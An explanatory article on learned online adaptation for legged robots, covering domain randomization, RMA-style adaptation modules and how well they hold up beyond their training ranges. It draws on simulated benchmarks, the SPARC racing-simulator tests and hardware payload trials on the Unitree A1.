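# How far learned online adaptation in legged robots extends beyond its randomized training ranges

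## Domain randomization, adaptation modules and the edge of the training range

Learned online adaptation controls walking robots with two neural networks. One estimates current physical conditions, such as the load on the robot's back or the grip of the floor, from the robot's recent movement. The other adjusts the gait to that estimate. Engineers train both networks in simulation, where they vary the physical conditions at random, and then run them on the real robot. Four-legged robots using this method have walked across mud, foam and oily plastic. It is harder to establish how far the method works beyond the conditions simulated in training, partly because a table of parameter ranges does not fully specify those conditions.

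A network called the policy controls the gait. A typical quadruped has twelve motors, three per leg. Many times a second, the policy takes in the joint angles, joint speeds, body tilt and its own previous output, and outputs a target angle for each joint. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller converts each target into a torque equal to a stiffness times the gap between the target and actual angles, minus a damping term. Since a joint pushes only when there is a gap, a leg under load always sags slightly short of its target.

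Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, sets the policy's weights. The simulated robot earns reward for following a commanded velocity and loses some for jerky or wasteful motion, and training adjusts the weights to increase the expected total. A fall ends the attempt, so the robot loses any reward it could still have earned. Simulation provides the necessary practice quickly. In *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*, Margolis, Yang and colleagues (2022) simulated 4,000 copies of the MIT Mini Cheetah, a 9 kg quadruped, in parallel and gathered the equivalent of 92 days of walking in under three hours on one graphics card.

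No simulator matches the real robot exactly, and the real floor is unknown in advance. The standard way to handle this is domain randomization, in which the simulator draws the uncertain physical parameters at random from set ranges so that the policy trains under many versions of the physics. Margolis and colleagues varied ground friction from 0.05 to 4, payload from −1 to 3 kg, the centre of mass by up to 10 cm and motor strength by up to 10% either way, along with the bounciness of the ground. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, compare domain randomization to robust control, in which an engineer designs a controller to cope with a bounded set of uncertainties. They say the hope is that the real world falls somewhere among the simulated ones. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion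 Policies* (2019) argues for ranges wide enough to cover the target robot, because existing learning methods are better suited to interpolation than extrapolation.

Training over a wider range of conditions can make a policy too cautious. Plain domain randomization looks for the policy π that maximizes the expected total reward J(π, e), averaged over all values of the hidden physical parameters e (the context) in the training range. The policy receives only the robot's state, without e. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a foot can push sideways with at most a tenth of the force that presses it down. On a surface with a coefficient of 1, it can push ten times as hard. A policy that cannot distinguish the two has to use the same push on both, and since a fall reduces the reward far more than a slow step does, the average favours the weak push. The robot therefore walks cautiously everywhere,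 even on grass, where it doesn't need to. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Domain Randomization* that a narrow range may leave out the conditions the robot actually meets, while a broad one can make the policy conservative.

### The two-stage scheme

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, short for Rapid Motor Adaptation, gave the usual way out of this dilemma its best-known form. In the first stage the simulator hands the context to the policy. The context e is a list of 17 numbers covering the mass and position of the payload, the strength of each motor, friction and local terrain height. An encoder network μ compresses them into a latent vector z of eight numbers, and the policy acts on it:

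z = μ(e)

a = π(x, a′, z)

Here x is the robot's current state, a′ the previous action and a the new one. Reinforcement learning trains μ and π together, so z comes to encode the context information that affects the best action and can drop the rest. Two contexts that call for the same gait can share a code, and z doesn't need to distinguish between parameters that have the same effect on the robot's motion.

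A real robot cannot measure e, so it cannot compute z this way. In the second stage a further network φ, the adaptation module, learns to recover z from the last half second of states and actions:

ẑ = φ(the last 50 states and actions)

loss = ‖ẑ − z‖²

Training the adaptation module φ is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator can supply the correct z for every stretch of walking. φ estimates z from the gap between commanded and actual movement, which depends on load, grip and motor strength. Kumar and colleagues collect the training histories while the policy runs on φ's own estimates, which are nearly random at first. The data therefore include stumbles and recoveries as well as the smooth walking that perfect estimates would produce.

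The teacher is the policy with access to e, and the student is the deployable policy that works from history alone. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues had already trained a student to match both the latent vector and the actions of its teacher. Margolis and colleagues trained φ alongside the teacher on a history of 15 steps, and found that the robot's top speed was not sensitive to that choice. Dai and colleagues' November 2026 method still matches a student's latent vector to a teacher's, but in a single stage.

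No weights change while the robot is walking, even after an hour under a heavy load. A test-time update, by contrast, changes parameters using data from the new conditions. On the robot of Kumar and colleagues, the policy π runs 100 times a second and the adaptation module φ runs ten times a second, both as fixed functions. "Adaptation" here therefore means inference, in which φ gives a different estimate ẑ because its input has changed. Lee and colleagues trained a decoder that turns a similar estimate, the student's internal code, back into physical quantities. As their robot stepped onto a wet whiteboard, the decoded friction fell with the first slip. It stayed low during the crossing and rose again about two seconds after the robot was back on normal ground.

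An adaptive policy of this kind is trained to maximize reward in each context of the training range, given an estimate of which context it is in. A robust policy has no such estimate and is trained to maximize reward in the worst case over a set of conditions, typically against an adversary, a second network that learns which pushes do the most damage. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes adaptation as performing best inside the training range but being reliable only there, while robust training carries over better to unfamiliar dynamics but is conservative in familiar ones. Plain domain randomization falls between the two, since it has no estimate but optimizes the average case rather than the worst. The term "robust" is used loosely. Kumar and colleagues label their domain-randomized baseline "Robust", although it was trained without an adversary.

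### Inside the range, past a bound, unmodelled

Interpolation means performing under conditions inside the training range, including values the simulator never sampled. Extrapolation means performing outside it. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a benchmark based on this distinction. For legged robots, it helps to separate two kinds of extrapolation, one where a parameter goes outside its range and one where something changes that no parameter describes.

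| Kind of test | What differs from training | Example for a policy trained on rigid ground with 0 to 6 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the range | Nothing, or a value between those drawn | 4 kg payload |
| Past a bound | A randomized parameter exceeds its limit | 9 kg payload |
| Unmodelled change | Something no randomized parameter describes | Missing lower leg |

Whether a test falls outside the training range depends on the training set-up as well as the test. A floor with a friction coefficient of 0.07 is inside the range used by Margolis and colleagues but below the minimum of 0.1 in *CARO* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026). Training can also cover the inside of a range unevenly. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes combinatorial interpolation, in which each value has occurred in training but never together with the others. Independent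 random draws can in principle produce every combination, but some are very rare. If a simulator draws five parameters independently and uniformly, all five land in their worst tenth together about once in 100,000 draws. A robot can therefore have had very little practice with a heavy load on a slick floor with weak motors, even though that combination is within its training range.

A harder complication is that the adaptation module receives a history of movement rather than the parameters themselves, so an unmodelled change may produce histories much like those in training. Lee and colleagues trained their controller only on rigid terrain, varying friction and applying random external forces to the body. They then added a 10 kg payload, 22.7% of the robot's weight, though it had never trained with one. The decoder represented the load as a downward external force, and the robot walked at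 about its usual speed. In dense vegetation, the decoder output a force opposing the motion, and the robot pushed through. By the same logic, mud may produce histories like those from low friction plus drag.

Cameras and laser scanners do not remove the effect. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) describes a controller that combines these sensors with proprioception and corrects its estimate of terrain height when a foot makes contact. The review *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022) reports that the estimate first placed the ground at the top of a foam block, then placed solid ground lower down after a leg sank through. The estimate could represent a hard surface at a different height, and it represented the soft block that way.

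These decoded readings are weaker evidence than they seem. The decoder can output only friction, force and terrain shape, so it could hardly have represented a payload as anything but "downward force". The fact that the robot kept walking is stronger evidence, because it shows that the response to the familiar condition worked well enough in the unfamiliar one. A familiar response may not always work in a new condition. For example, a robot that responds to mud as it would to ice may take quick, light steps when it needs to pull its feet free.

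A list of randomized parameters is therefore not enough to determine whether a test is extrapolation for the network. A paper's table of ranges shows whether the context is new, but the history may still resemble those seen in training. Checking the history requires the training histories or a network that outputs an estimate of its own uncertainty.

### Nine kilograms after training to six

Kumar and colleagues trained a controller for a 12 kg quadruped with payloads of 0 to 6 kg, then loaded the real robot with up to 12 kg. A simple calculation can estimate how a 9 kg payload, which is outside the training range, affects the knees. In a trot, two legs carry the robot at a time. If each foot touches the ground 10 cm in front of or behind its knee, and dynamics are ignored, each supporting knee must hold about 5.9 N m with no load, 8.8 N m with 6 kg and 10.3 N m with 9 kg. At the robot's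 joint stiffness of 55 N m per radian, the knee sags behind its target by about 6.1, 9.2 and 10.7 degrees respectively.

Kumar and colleagues also varied the motors' strength by 10% and their stiffness between 50 and 60 in their simulator. A 6 kg load on the weakest and softest motors gives a sag of about 11.2 degrees, more than 9 kg does on normal ones. From sag alone, φ therefore cannot distinguish the 9 kg load, which is past the training bound, from a combination of conditions within the training range. But a heavier load adds momentum and weak motors do not, so the two cases should differ when the robot turns, brakes or trips.

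The attempt can fail in four places.

The history φ receives may be unfamiliar. With 9 kg aboard, the body drops faster at each step and swings further after a push, in patterns absent from training. Queeney and colleagues point out that φ is reliable only for histories like those in training, because nothing has constrained its output for others. Dai and colleagues argue that history encoders reconstruct physical conditions poorly under severe disturbance.

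The latent vector may be wrong. φ could mistake the load for weak motors, or return the code for 6 kg because it has never had to produce one for a heavier load. Such errors occur even within the training range. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (Kumar, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied the scheme to the two-legged robot Cassie. φ's error never became low enough in training, and a policy trained on the true z performed much worse when it ran on the estimate. Training the policy further on the imperfect estimates fixed this. *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals* (2020) had raised a related concern, that a policy may come to depend on z describing the dynamics accurately, and it limited how much information z could carry.

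The policy may have no suitable gait for the vector it receives. Even if φ worked perfectly and returned μ(e) for a 9 kg load, the encoder μ would not have been trained on such an e, nor π on the resulting z. An oracle policy, which is given the true context, also extrapolates past the training bound. It may produce something like the 6 kg gait, which could be enough for 7 kg but too little for 9 kg.

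Finally, the motors may not produce enough torque. If one leg has to catch the whole loaded robot for an instant, its knee needs about 21 N m under the assumptions above. Margolis and colleagues give a limit of 17 N m for the Mini Cheetah's motors. Motors with that limit could not support such a landing, whatever the policy's estimate or gait, though a policy that avoided one-legged landings might not need them to.

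Experiments can distinguish some of these explanations. If the oracle policy walks where the adaptive one falls, the fault lies in φ's estimate. If a policy succeeds after being retrained with the heavier load, the motors were strong enough. Queeney and colleagues ran the second test in simulation. Their adaptive policy did worse than the robust one at 9 kg when trained on loads up to 3 kg, but it was the best of the policies compared once its training range extended to 9 kg.

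In simulations by Yang and colleagues, an adaptation module let a quadruped carry far more than its training maximum before success dropped steeply. They trained several controllers on flat ground with at most 3 kg added to the robot's 5.6 kg torso, then tested them with heavier loads on five kinds of terrain, four of them new. Their version of RMA completed 84.6% of runs with 8.4 kg added, nearly three times the training limit, and 36.4% with 11.2 kg. A policy without an adaptation module completed 1.0% and 0% at the same loads. Too little torque cannot explain the whole drop, because another controller, which adds a signal computed from a physical model of the joints, still completed 64.5% of runs on the same simulated robot at the heaviest load. At least part of the loss arose earlier in the chain, in the history, the latent vector or the gait, but success rates alone do not show which.

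## Early simulated tests: an identification network and a generalization benchmark

Four years before RMA, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, built a controller from the same two parts, a policy and a network that estimates physical conditions from recent motion. Their network outputs physical quantities such as mass and friction instead of the compressed code used in RMA. All their tests ran in simulation. In the one test that went beyond the training bounds, the controller performed better with its own estimates than with the true values.

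### A universal policy and its estimator

Yu and colleagues call the first part the universal policy. It trains with access to the true context, as RMA's policy does in its first stage. They trained it for 500 updates, each on 50,000 to 150,000 simulated steps, using TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

The second part estimates the context from the current state and the previous three states and actions. Yu and colleagues first trained it on motion recorded while the policy had the true context. The combined controller then performed much worse than the policy did with the true values. The estimator had not been trained on the motion that follows a wrong estimate, so one error led to unfamiliar motion, which led to further errors. Yu and colleagues then collected more training data while the policy ran on the estimator's own output,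 as RMA's training also does. After three to five rounds, the controller came close to the policy with the true context.

There were four tasks. A cart had to balance two linked poles, with the lower pole's centre of mass up to 0.6 m off-centre. A robot arm had to throw a block of unknown mass to a height of 2 m. A one-legged hopper had to move forward on floors with friction between 0.3 and 1.0. A cart had to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it without knowing the pole's length (0.2 to 0.8 m) or the mass at its tip (0.1 to 1.0 kg).

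The hopper is the only legged machine among them. Even when its policy was given the true friction, it hopped well only at 0.6 and above. Yu and colleagues also ran it on a track with a friction of 0.9, except for a 10 m patch where the friction differed. The estimating controller did about as well as the policy given the true values, and sometimes better, while a policy whose friction input stayed at 0.9 did worse. In one run the patch had a friction of 0.55, inside the training range, and the estimate followed the change, although friction had never changed mid-run in training.

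Yu and colleagues tested only the swing-up task beyond its training ranges. They lengthened the pole from 0.8 to 1.4 m while raising the tip mass from 1.0 to 1.9 kg, which doubled the width of both ranges. At the far end, the tip mass exerts about 3.3 times as much gravitational torque at a given tilt as in the longest, heaviest case from training, but the cart's force limit was still 40 N. They report that the estimating controller "significantly outperforms" the policy with the true parameters, and they show the gap on a graph without giving scores in the text. Because both parameters rose together, the test didn't cover other combinations of length and mass outside the training ranges.

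### How a wrong estimate can help

Suppose the pole is 1.1 m long and carries 1.45 kg, and neither value occurred in training. The policy with the true context receives both values exactly but, like any oracle policy past a training bound, may still respond poorly.

The estimator's training targets never exceeded 0.8 m and 1.0 kg, so its output will probably stay near those values, although its final layer does not enforce a limit. If it returns roughly 0.8 m and 1.0 kg, the policy acts as it learned to act for the longest, heaviest pole in training, even though the actual pole is different. The policy still receives the pole's angle at every step and can correct for some of the error.

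Yu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the estimate may vary over time, so that the controller in effect switches between behaviours it has already learned. It might act as if it were controlling one pole during the swing and a different one during the balance.

Capping the true values at 0.8 m and 1.0 kg before giving them to the policy could separate the two explanations. If the capped policy matched the estimating controller, staying inside the range would be enough to explain the advantage. If it did worse, the variation over time would matter. Yu and colleagues compared only the estimated and uncapped true values. Their swing-up estimator also had to infer the cart and pole velocities, which the other policy received directly, so the length and mass estimates may not account for the whole difference.

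### Three versions of six tasks

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared robust and adaptive training under one protocol. It used four classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and two simulated runners, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah. Each task has three versions. The Deterministic version (D) keeps the physical parameters fixed, the Random version (R) draws them from a range around the fixed values, and the Extreme version (E) draws them from bands on either side of that range. For HalfCheetah the values are:

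| Parameter | Deterministic | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power factor | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.10 | 0.50 to 0.70, or 1.10 to 1.30 |
| Torso density | 1000 | 750 to 1250 | 500 to 750, or 1250 to 1500 |
| Friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

In the Extreme version, every parameter lies outside its Random range, which usually makes the task harder. But in MountainCar, where a car must climb a hill, the Extreme version includes light cars with strong engines, and some policies succeeded more often there.

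Success means reaching a goal, such as walking 20 m. The benchmark trains and tests each method on all pairs of versions and labels each pair with two letters, so that RE means training on Random and testing on Extreme. It then reports three scores:

Default = DD

Interpolation = RR

Extrapolation = (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3)

The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three parts, so a zero in any part makes the whole score zero. Two of the parts come from policies trained on a single fixed set of physical parameters. Only the third, RE, measures how a policy trained with domain randomization performs outside the randomized ranges, and the published results give only the combined score. This matters most for adaptive methods, because a policy trained in one context has no reason to learn to tell contexts apart.

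### Worst-case training and recurrent adaptation

The benchmark tested two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, both alone and combined with two methods intended to improve generalization.

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) is a form of robust training that simulates many attempts under different physics and updates the policy only on the worst fraction ε. On a simulated hopper, training on the worst tenth instead of the worst half lowered the average reward only from 3122 to 3063, while the 10th-percentile reward rose from 1196 to 2848. Varying friction, joint damping and joint inertia in training also gave a hopper some tolerance to changes in torso mass, which was held fixed. It coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training varied the mass too.

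The second method, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), is adaptive. It uses a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The network's inputs are the current state, the previous action and reward, and a flag for the end of an episode. Its internal state persists throughout a trial, which is a series of episodes under the same conditions. The weights stay fixed during a trial, so any adaptation happens in the internal state. RL² has no separate estimator and no training target for the context, so it must learn to identify the context from reward alone. Duan and colleagues tested it on slot-machine problems, small decision problems and maze navigation, where it often came close to algorithms designed by hand.

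The benchmark ran most methods with both an ordinary feedforward network, which has no memory, and a recurrent one. These are average success rates across the six tasks:

| Method | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | feedforward | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| A2C | recurrent | 81.3% | 72.2% | 60.8% |
| PPO | feedforward | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| PPO | recurrent | 26.5% | 41.0% | 21.6% |
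| EPOpt with A2C | feedforward | 2.5% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO | feedforward | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| RL² with A2C | recurrent | 45.8% | 46.3% | 33.5% |
| RL² with PPO | recurrent | 22.2% | 29.9% | 21.4% |

Plain A2C had the best average extrapolation score, but results varied widely between tasks. On HalfCheetah, feedforward PPO scored 95.0% on interpolation and 38.5% on extrapolation. Worst-case training with EPOpt raised the extrapolation score to 53.4%. On Hopper, EPOpt roughly doubled PPO's scores, from 39.7% to 80.8% on interpolation and from 10.4% to 21.4% on extrapolation, though nearly four in five attempts outside the training range still failed. EPOpt helped only with PPO, on the three tasks with continuous actions. With A2C, it mostly failed to learn even the fixed tasks.

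### Why RL² scored poorly

The Default column covers training and testing under one fixed set of conditions, where there is nothing to adapt to, and RL² reached only 45.8% with A2C and 22.2% with PPO. On Hopper it failed almost completely in every version. Because it had not learned to hop, those results are weak evidence about whether adaptation extends past the training range.

Recurrent PPO without RL² also did badly, scoring 26.5% against 78.2% for feedforward PPO, so much of the problem was in training recurrent networks with PPO. Longer trials lowered the scores of RL² with A2C from 65.2% on interpolation and 55.8% on extrapolation with one episode per trial to 41.1% and 28.0% with five.

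In the single-episode case, RL² with A2C differs from recurrent A2C only in receiving three extra inputs: the previous action, the reward and the end-of-episode flag. These should help identify the context, yet recurrent A2C scored higher on all three measures. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes that RL² could not use the information in its history effectively and needed a different network design.

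Later work supports a training problem rather than a limit on adaptation itself. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) tested a carefully tuned recurrent policy on HalfCheetah and Hopper. They trained it with a different algorithm, TD3, which reuses stored experience, and gave the policy and the value estimate separate recurrent networks. Sharing one network had prevented learning in two simpler tasks. The policy scored 98.9% on interpolation and 65.6% on extrapolation for HalfCheetah, and 75.7% and 29.9% for Hopper. Ni and colleagues describe their extrapolation score as training on one range and testing on a separate one, so it may not match the benchmark's three-part mean exactly. But the gap on Hopper, where RL² scored zero, is too wide for a difference in scoring to explain.

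Their best policy used only observations, not past actions or rewards. Shortening its history from 64 steps to 5 also raised its extrapolation score on Hopper from about 29% to 42%, so more history did not mean better adaptation. The poor RL² result is thus evidence about how hard the method was to train in 2018. Where RL² with A2C did learn a task, its extrapolation score was close to that of ordinary recurrent A2C, at 40.8% against 43.0% on HalfCheetah and 81.8% against 79.6% on Pendulum.

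### SPARC: unfamiliar cars and stronger winds

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) tested history-based adaptation with methods that trained successfully. Its method, SPARC, merges RMA's two training stages into one by training an expert policy (the teacher) together with an adaptation module that uses a 50-step history. The rest of the deployable policy consists of layers copied repeatedly from the expert during training. The deployable policy also collects the training experience, as in RMA's second stage.

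Most of the tests used Gran Turismo 7, a racing simulator with about 500 cars. Grooten and colleagues ranked the cars by how unusual their features were, such as mass, dimensions and drive type. They trained on the most typical 80% and tested on the remaining 100 or so, including a racing kart and a heavy pickup truck. Some of these cars may be unusual more for their combination of features than for any single value, so the test may mix new combinations with values outside the training range.

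The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar cars that completed a lap on each of three tracks, averaged over three training runs. The history-only policy receives the same history but trains without the context, and the oracle receives no history.

| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history or context | 95.2% | 81.9% | 100% |
| History only | 92.6% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
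| RMA | 97.1% | 78.0% | 100% |
| SPARC | 98.1% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Oracle | 90.9% | 89.6% | 85.3% |

SPARC did best overall, but adaptation did not help reliably. On the Nürburgring, the longest track, RMA did worse than the policy without any history. It had also done worse there with familiar cars, completing 88.0% of laps against 95.9%, so the weakness was not specific to unfamiliar conditions. RMA requires the designer to freeze one version of the expert before training the adaptation module against it, and Grooten and colleagues attribute SPARC's advantage to avoiding this step.

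The oracle's results resemble the 2017 finding. It was the fastest policy on all three tracks with familiar cars, but completed the fewest laps on two of the tracks with unfamiliar cars. Grooten and colleagues suggest that the oracle is limited by having no history, which may contain other useful information. Ni and colleagues, whose oracle policies also often did worse than their recurrent one, attribute this to settings tuned for the recurrent policy. Neither account easily explains why this oracle led on familiar cars but fell behind on unfamiliar ones. A policy would show that pattern if it relied heavily on its context input and responded badly to values it never received in training.

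Having true information does not always hurt the oracle, however. Grooten and colleagues also trained simulated runners in wind and tested them over a range of wind speeds twice as wide as in training. On Hopper, the oracle earned an average reward of 1710 outside the training range, against 1348 for SPARC. On HalfCheetah, SPARC did better, with 10,018 against the oracle's 7821. RMA earned 9034 there and the policy without history or context only 5725, so adaptation clearly helped. On the third runner, Walker2d, SPARC earned 2528 and the policy without history 2496, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

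A more controlled test used one car, with engine power and mass each varied between 75% and 125% of normal in training and between 50% and 150% in testing. Outside the training range, SPARC completed 99.9% of laps, RMA 99.2% and the policy without history 98.8%. Over about 960 test runs, that is roughly one failure for SPARC, eight for RMA and twelve for the policy without history. The test was too easy to separate the methods by completion alone. RMA failed mostly with light cars and powerful engines, a difficult combination in which both parameters were outside their training ranges.

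In March 2025, an update to the game changed its driving physics. The context listed only features of the car, so this change was unmodelled. The longer version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), tested policies trained before the update on unfamiliar cars at Grand Valley. SPARC's completion rate fell from 98.1% to 97.1%, while RMA's fell from 95.2% to 81.6%. The history-only policy fell from 94.2% to 72.8%, slightly further than the policy with neither history nor context, which fell from 93.2% to 74.8%. Access to recent motion was therefore not enough to cope with the new physics. SPARC and RMA, which had both learned to match a latent vector built from the true context, held up better, and SPARC, which learned it in a single stage, held up best.

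## RMA on the A1 quadruped: trained to 6 kg, loaded to 12 kg

In 2021, Kumar and colleagues ran RMA on a physical Unitree A1, a 12 kg quadruped, with up to 12 kg on its back after training with at most 6 kg. In Facebook AI's *AI now enables robots to adapt rapidly to changing real world conditions* (2021), the same researchers announced that an RMA robot could "adjust to situations programmers never even considered". Their paper is more cautious, listing among the reasons the method works that the situations seen in training "should encompass what the robot will encounter in the real world". The 12 kg load was outside the training range, so the result appears to support the announcement more than the paper's condition.

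### The controller as built

The policy π receives 50 numbers: 30 for the robot's state (including four flags for which feet touch the ground), 12 for the previous action, and eight for the latent vector z. The robot has no camera and no direct measurement of its own speed.

Twelve of the 17 numbers in the context are motor strengths, one for each motor. The terrain height in the context is deliberately coarse so that the policy doesn't depend on precise sensing of the ground. The simulator also varies the stiffness and damping of the PD controller, but Kumar and colleagues left both out of the context, so the policy has only domain randomization to handle them. The real A1 ran with a stiffness of 55, the middle of its training range, and a damping of 0.8, the upper limit of its range.

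The reward function rewards forward speed only up to 0.35 m/s, so the robot learned a slow walk. It also penalizes mechanical work, jerky torques, hard footfalls and slipping feet. The robot would learn to stand still if these penalties were at full strength from the start, so training begins with them close to zero and raises them gradually. Training uses randomly generated rough ground instead of the artificial pushes that other teams use. The policy and encoder trained for 1.2 billion simulated steps, which took about 24 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The adaptation module needed another 80 million steps and three hours.

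The A1's onboard computer is too slow to run everything at full rate, so the policy reuses each latent vector from φ for about ten successive actions. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single network that acted directly on the history. It produced an unnatural gait, did poorly in simulation and could run only ten times a second on the robot.

### How far the simulated test left the training range

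Kumar and colleagues drew the test conditions for their main simulated comparison from ranges slightly wider than the training ranges. The last column below assumes that the simulator draws each value uniformly.

| Parameter | Training range | Test range | Share of test values inside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload (kg) | 0 to 6 | 0 to 7 | 86% |
| Friction | 0.05 to 4.5 | 0.04 to 6.0 | 75% |
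| Joint stiffness | 50 to 60 | 45 to 65 | 50% |
| Joint damping | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 67% |
| Centre of mass | −0.15 to 0.15 | −0.18 to 0.18 | 83% |
| Motor strength | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.88 to 1.22 | 59% |

The published table gives the centre of mass in centimetres, which would make the largest shift 1.5 mm. *Rapid Adaptation for Robot Control* (Kumar, 2023), the lead researcher's later doctoral thesis, lists the same training range in metres, so "cm" is probably an error. The share inside the range is the same in either unit.

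If the draws are independent, the chance that all six values fall inside the training range is the product of the six shares, about 10%. This treats motor strength as one value for the whole robot. If the simulator draws a separate strength for each of the twelve motors, all twelve fall inside the range in about 0.2% of draws, and all the parameters do in about 0.03%.

Only 10% of the test draws fall inside the training range on all six parameters, but the rest are not far outside it. The heaviest load is 1 kg over the training limit. Most of the out-of-range friction and motor strength values are too high, which is probably easier for the robot than too low. A quarter of the friction values are above 4.5, where feet hardly slip, and only about one in 600 is below 0.05. Some 35% of motor strengths are too high and 6% too low. Strong motors are not always harmless, since RMA's failures in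 the racing simulator came mostly with light, powerful cars. But even if high friction and high motor strength count as inside the range, the share of draws inside on all six parameters rises only to about 22%.

The test also changed conditions more often, redrawing the simulator's parameters with a probability of 0.01 at each step, up from 0.004 in training. At 100 steps per second, that is about once every second instead of every 2.5 seconds. The adaptation module uses the last half second of data, so about 40% of its histories in the test mix data from before and after a change, compared with 18% in training. The score therefore depends on how quickly the module adapts as well as how far beyond its training ranges it can adapt.

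### The simulated scores

Kumar and colleagues averaged each result over three training runs with 1,000 test episodes each:

| Controller | Success rate | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (true latent vector) | 76.2% | 1.35 m |
| RMA | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Plain domain randomization | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Explicit identification | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| RMA with the module switched off | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
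| Latent vector optimized on test data | 41.7% | 0.95 m |

RMA recovered about 80% of the oracle's advantage over plain domain randomization, so the errors in φ's estimates had little effect on performance. The oracle still failed almost a quarter of the time. Without a matching score for conditions inside the training range, it is impossible to tell how many of those failures came from exceeding that range and how many from rough ground or frequent changes in conditions.

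The explicit identification baseline follows the 2017 design of Yu and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues take its low score as evidence that estimating the physical parameters is difficult and unnecessary, but one baseline's score does not rule out explicit estimates in general. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes a controller that adapts through an explicit representation of the robot's changed body. With 5 kg on its trunk, a real quadruped kept walking under this controller but failed early under the same team's policy without adaptation. In simulation, the controller also did better than an end-to-end baseline whose estimate was only implicit.

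The method that optimized the latent vector on data from the test conditions scored lowest. It needed 40,000 steps of experience, but the conditions changed roughly every 100 steps.

In their supplement, Kumar and colleagues test how performance falls with distance from the training range by varying one parameter at a time and keeping the others inside their training ranges. A single success rate cannot show this, because it pools draws that barely leave the training range with draws that leave it on several parameters at once. The test uses 100 trials for each of three trained policies, with payloads up to 15 kg, friction down to 0.0125, and ground rougher than in training. The results are plotted as curves, without a table of values. Kumar and colleagues report that RMA did best on success rate, time before a fall and reward, and came closest to the oracle. The methods it beat included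 plain domain randomization, and this is the study's only comparison of the two at loads far beyond 6 kg.

*FADA* (2026), a later paper, gives numbers for such a sweep. It trained a simulated humanoid with loads between −3 and 6 kg and tested it with up to 30 kg. Without any update to its networks, the robot often fell early at 15 to 20 kg, and at 20 kg it lasted for 43% of the commanded steps.

### On the real robot

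Indoors, Kumar and colleagues ran five trials per method on each task, but stopped after two if a method failed badly, to protect the robot. They compared RMA with the controller that Unitree ships with the A1 and with RMA's own policy with the adaptation module switched off. In the payload test, the robot had to walk 3 m. They did not compare RMA with another controller outdoors.

| Test | RMA's result | Trials | Relation to training |
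|---|---|---|---|
| Payload up to 12 kg | "High success rate" at 12 kg | 5 per load | Past a bound above 6 kg |
| Memory-foam mattress, uneven foam | 100% | 5 each | Unmodelled: soft ground |
| Stepping down 15 cm | 80% | 5 | Single tall step, not in the training terrain |
| Oily plastic sheet, feet wrapped in plastic | 90% | Not given | Probably inside: friction went down to 0.05 |
| Sand, mud, tall grass | 100% | Not given | Unmodelled: sinking or obstructed feet |
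| Walking down stairs on a hiking trail | 70% | Not given | Stairs, not in the training terrain |
| Piles of cement and pebbles | 80% | Not given | Unmodelled: loose ground |

Most of these tests lie outside the training range, though in different ways. The soft surfaces are similar to the mud and snow on which other robots were tested after training on rigid ground. The oily sheet is the test most likely to fall within the range, because the simulated robot had trained on very slippery floors, but Kumar and colleagues don't report a measurement of the sheet's friction.

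The indoor scores come from small numbers of trials, so they can distinguish a controller that works from one that doesn't, but not 80% from 100%. A robot with a true success rate of 55% would still complete five out of five trials about 5% of the time.

In the payload test, RMA held its body height and carried up to 12 kg. Unitree's controller, rated for 5 kg, began to sag at 8 kg and eventually fell as the load grew. With the adaptation module switched off, RMA's policy rarely fell but failed to move forward with more than 8 kg.

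To see how the module responds, Kumar and colleagues threw a 5 kg sandbag onto the robot's back while it walked. The body dipped, and two of the eight numbers in the estimated latent vector jumped. The robot then regained its height and roughly its old stepping rhythm, with higher knee torque. On the oily sheet, two other numbers changed at the first slip and stayed changed during the crossing. Both examples show fast adaptation, but 5 kg is inside the training range and the oil probably is too. The published latent traces cover only these two cases, so they don't show what φ estimated at 12 kg.

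### The missing baseline

Comparing RMA with a policy trained on the same randomization but without the latent vector would show what the adaptation module adds. Kumar and colleagues tested that policy in simulation but not on the real robot, again to avoid damage. On hardware, the only comparison that isolates the module is between RMA with the module on and RMA with it off.

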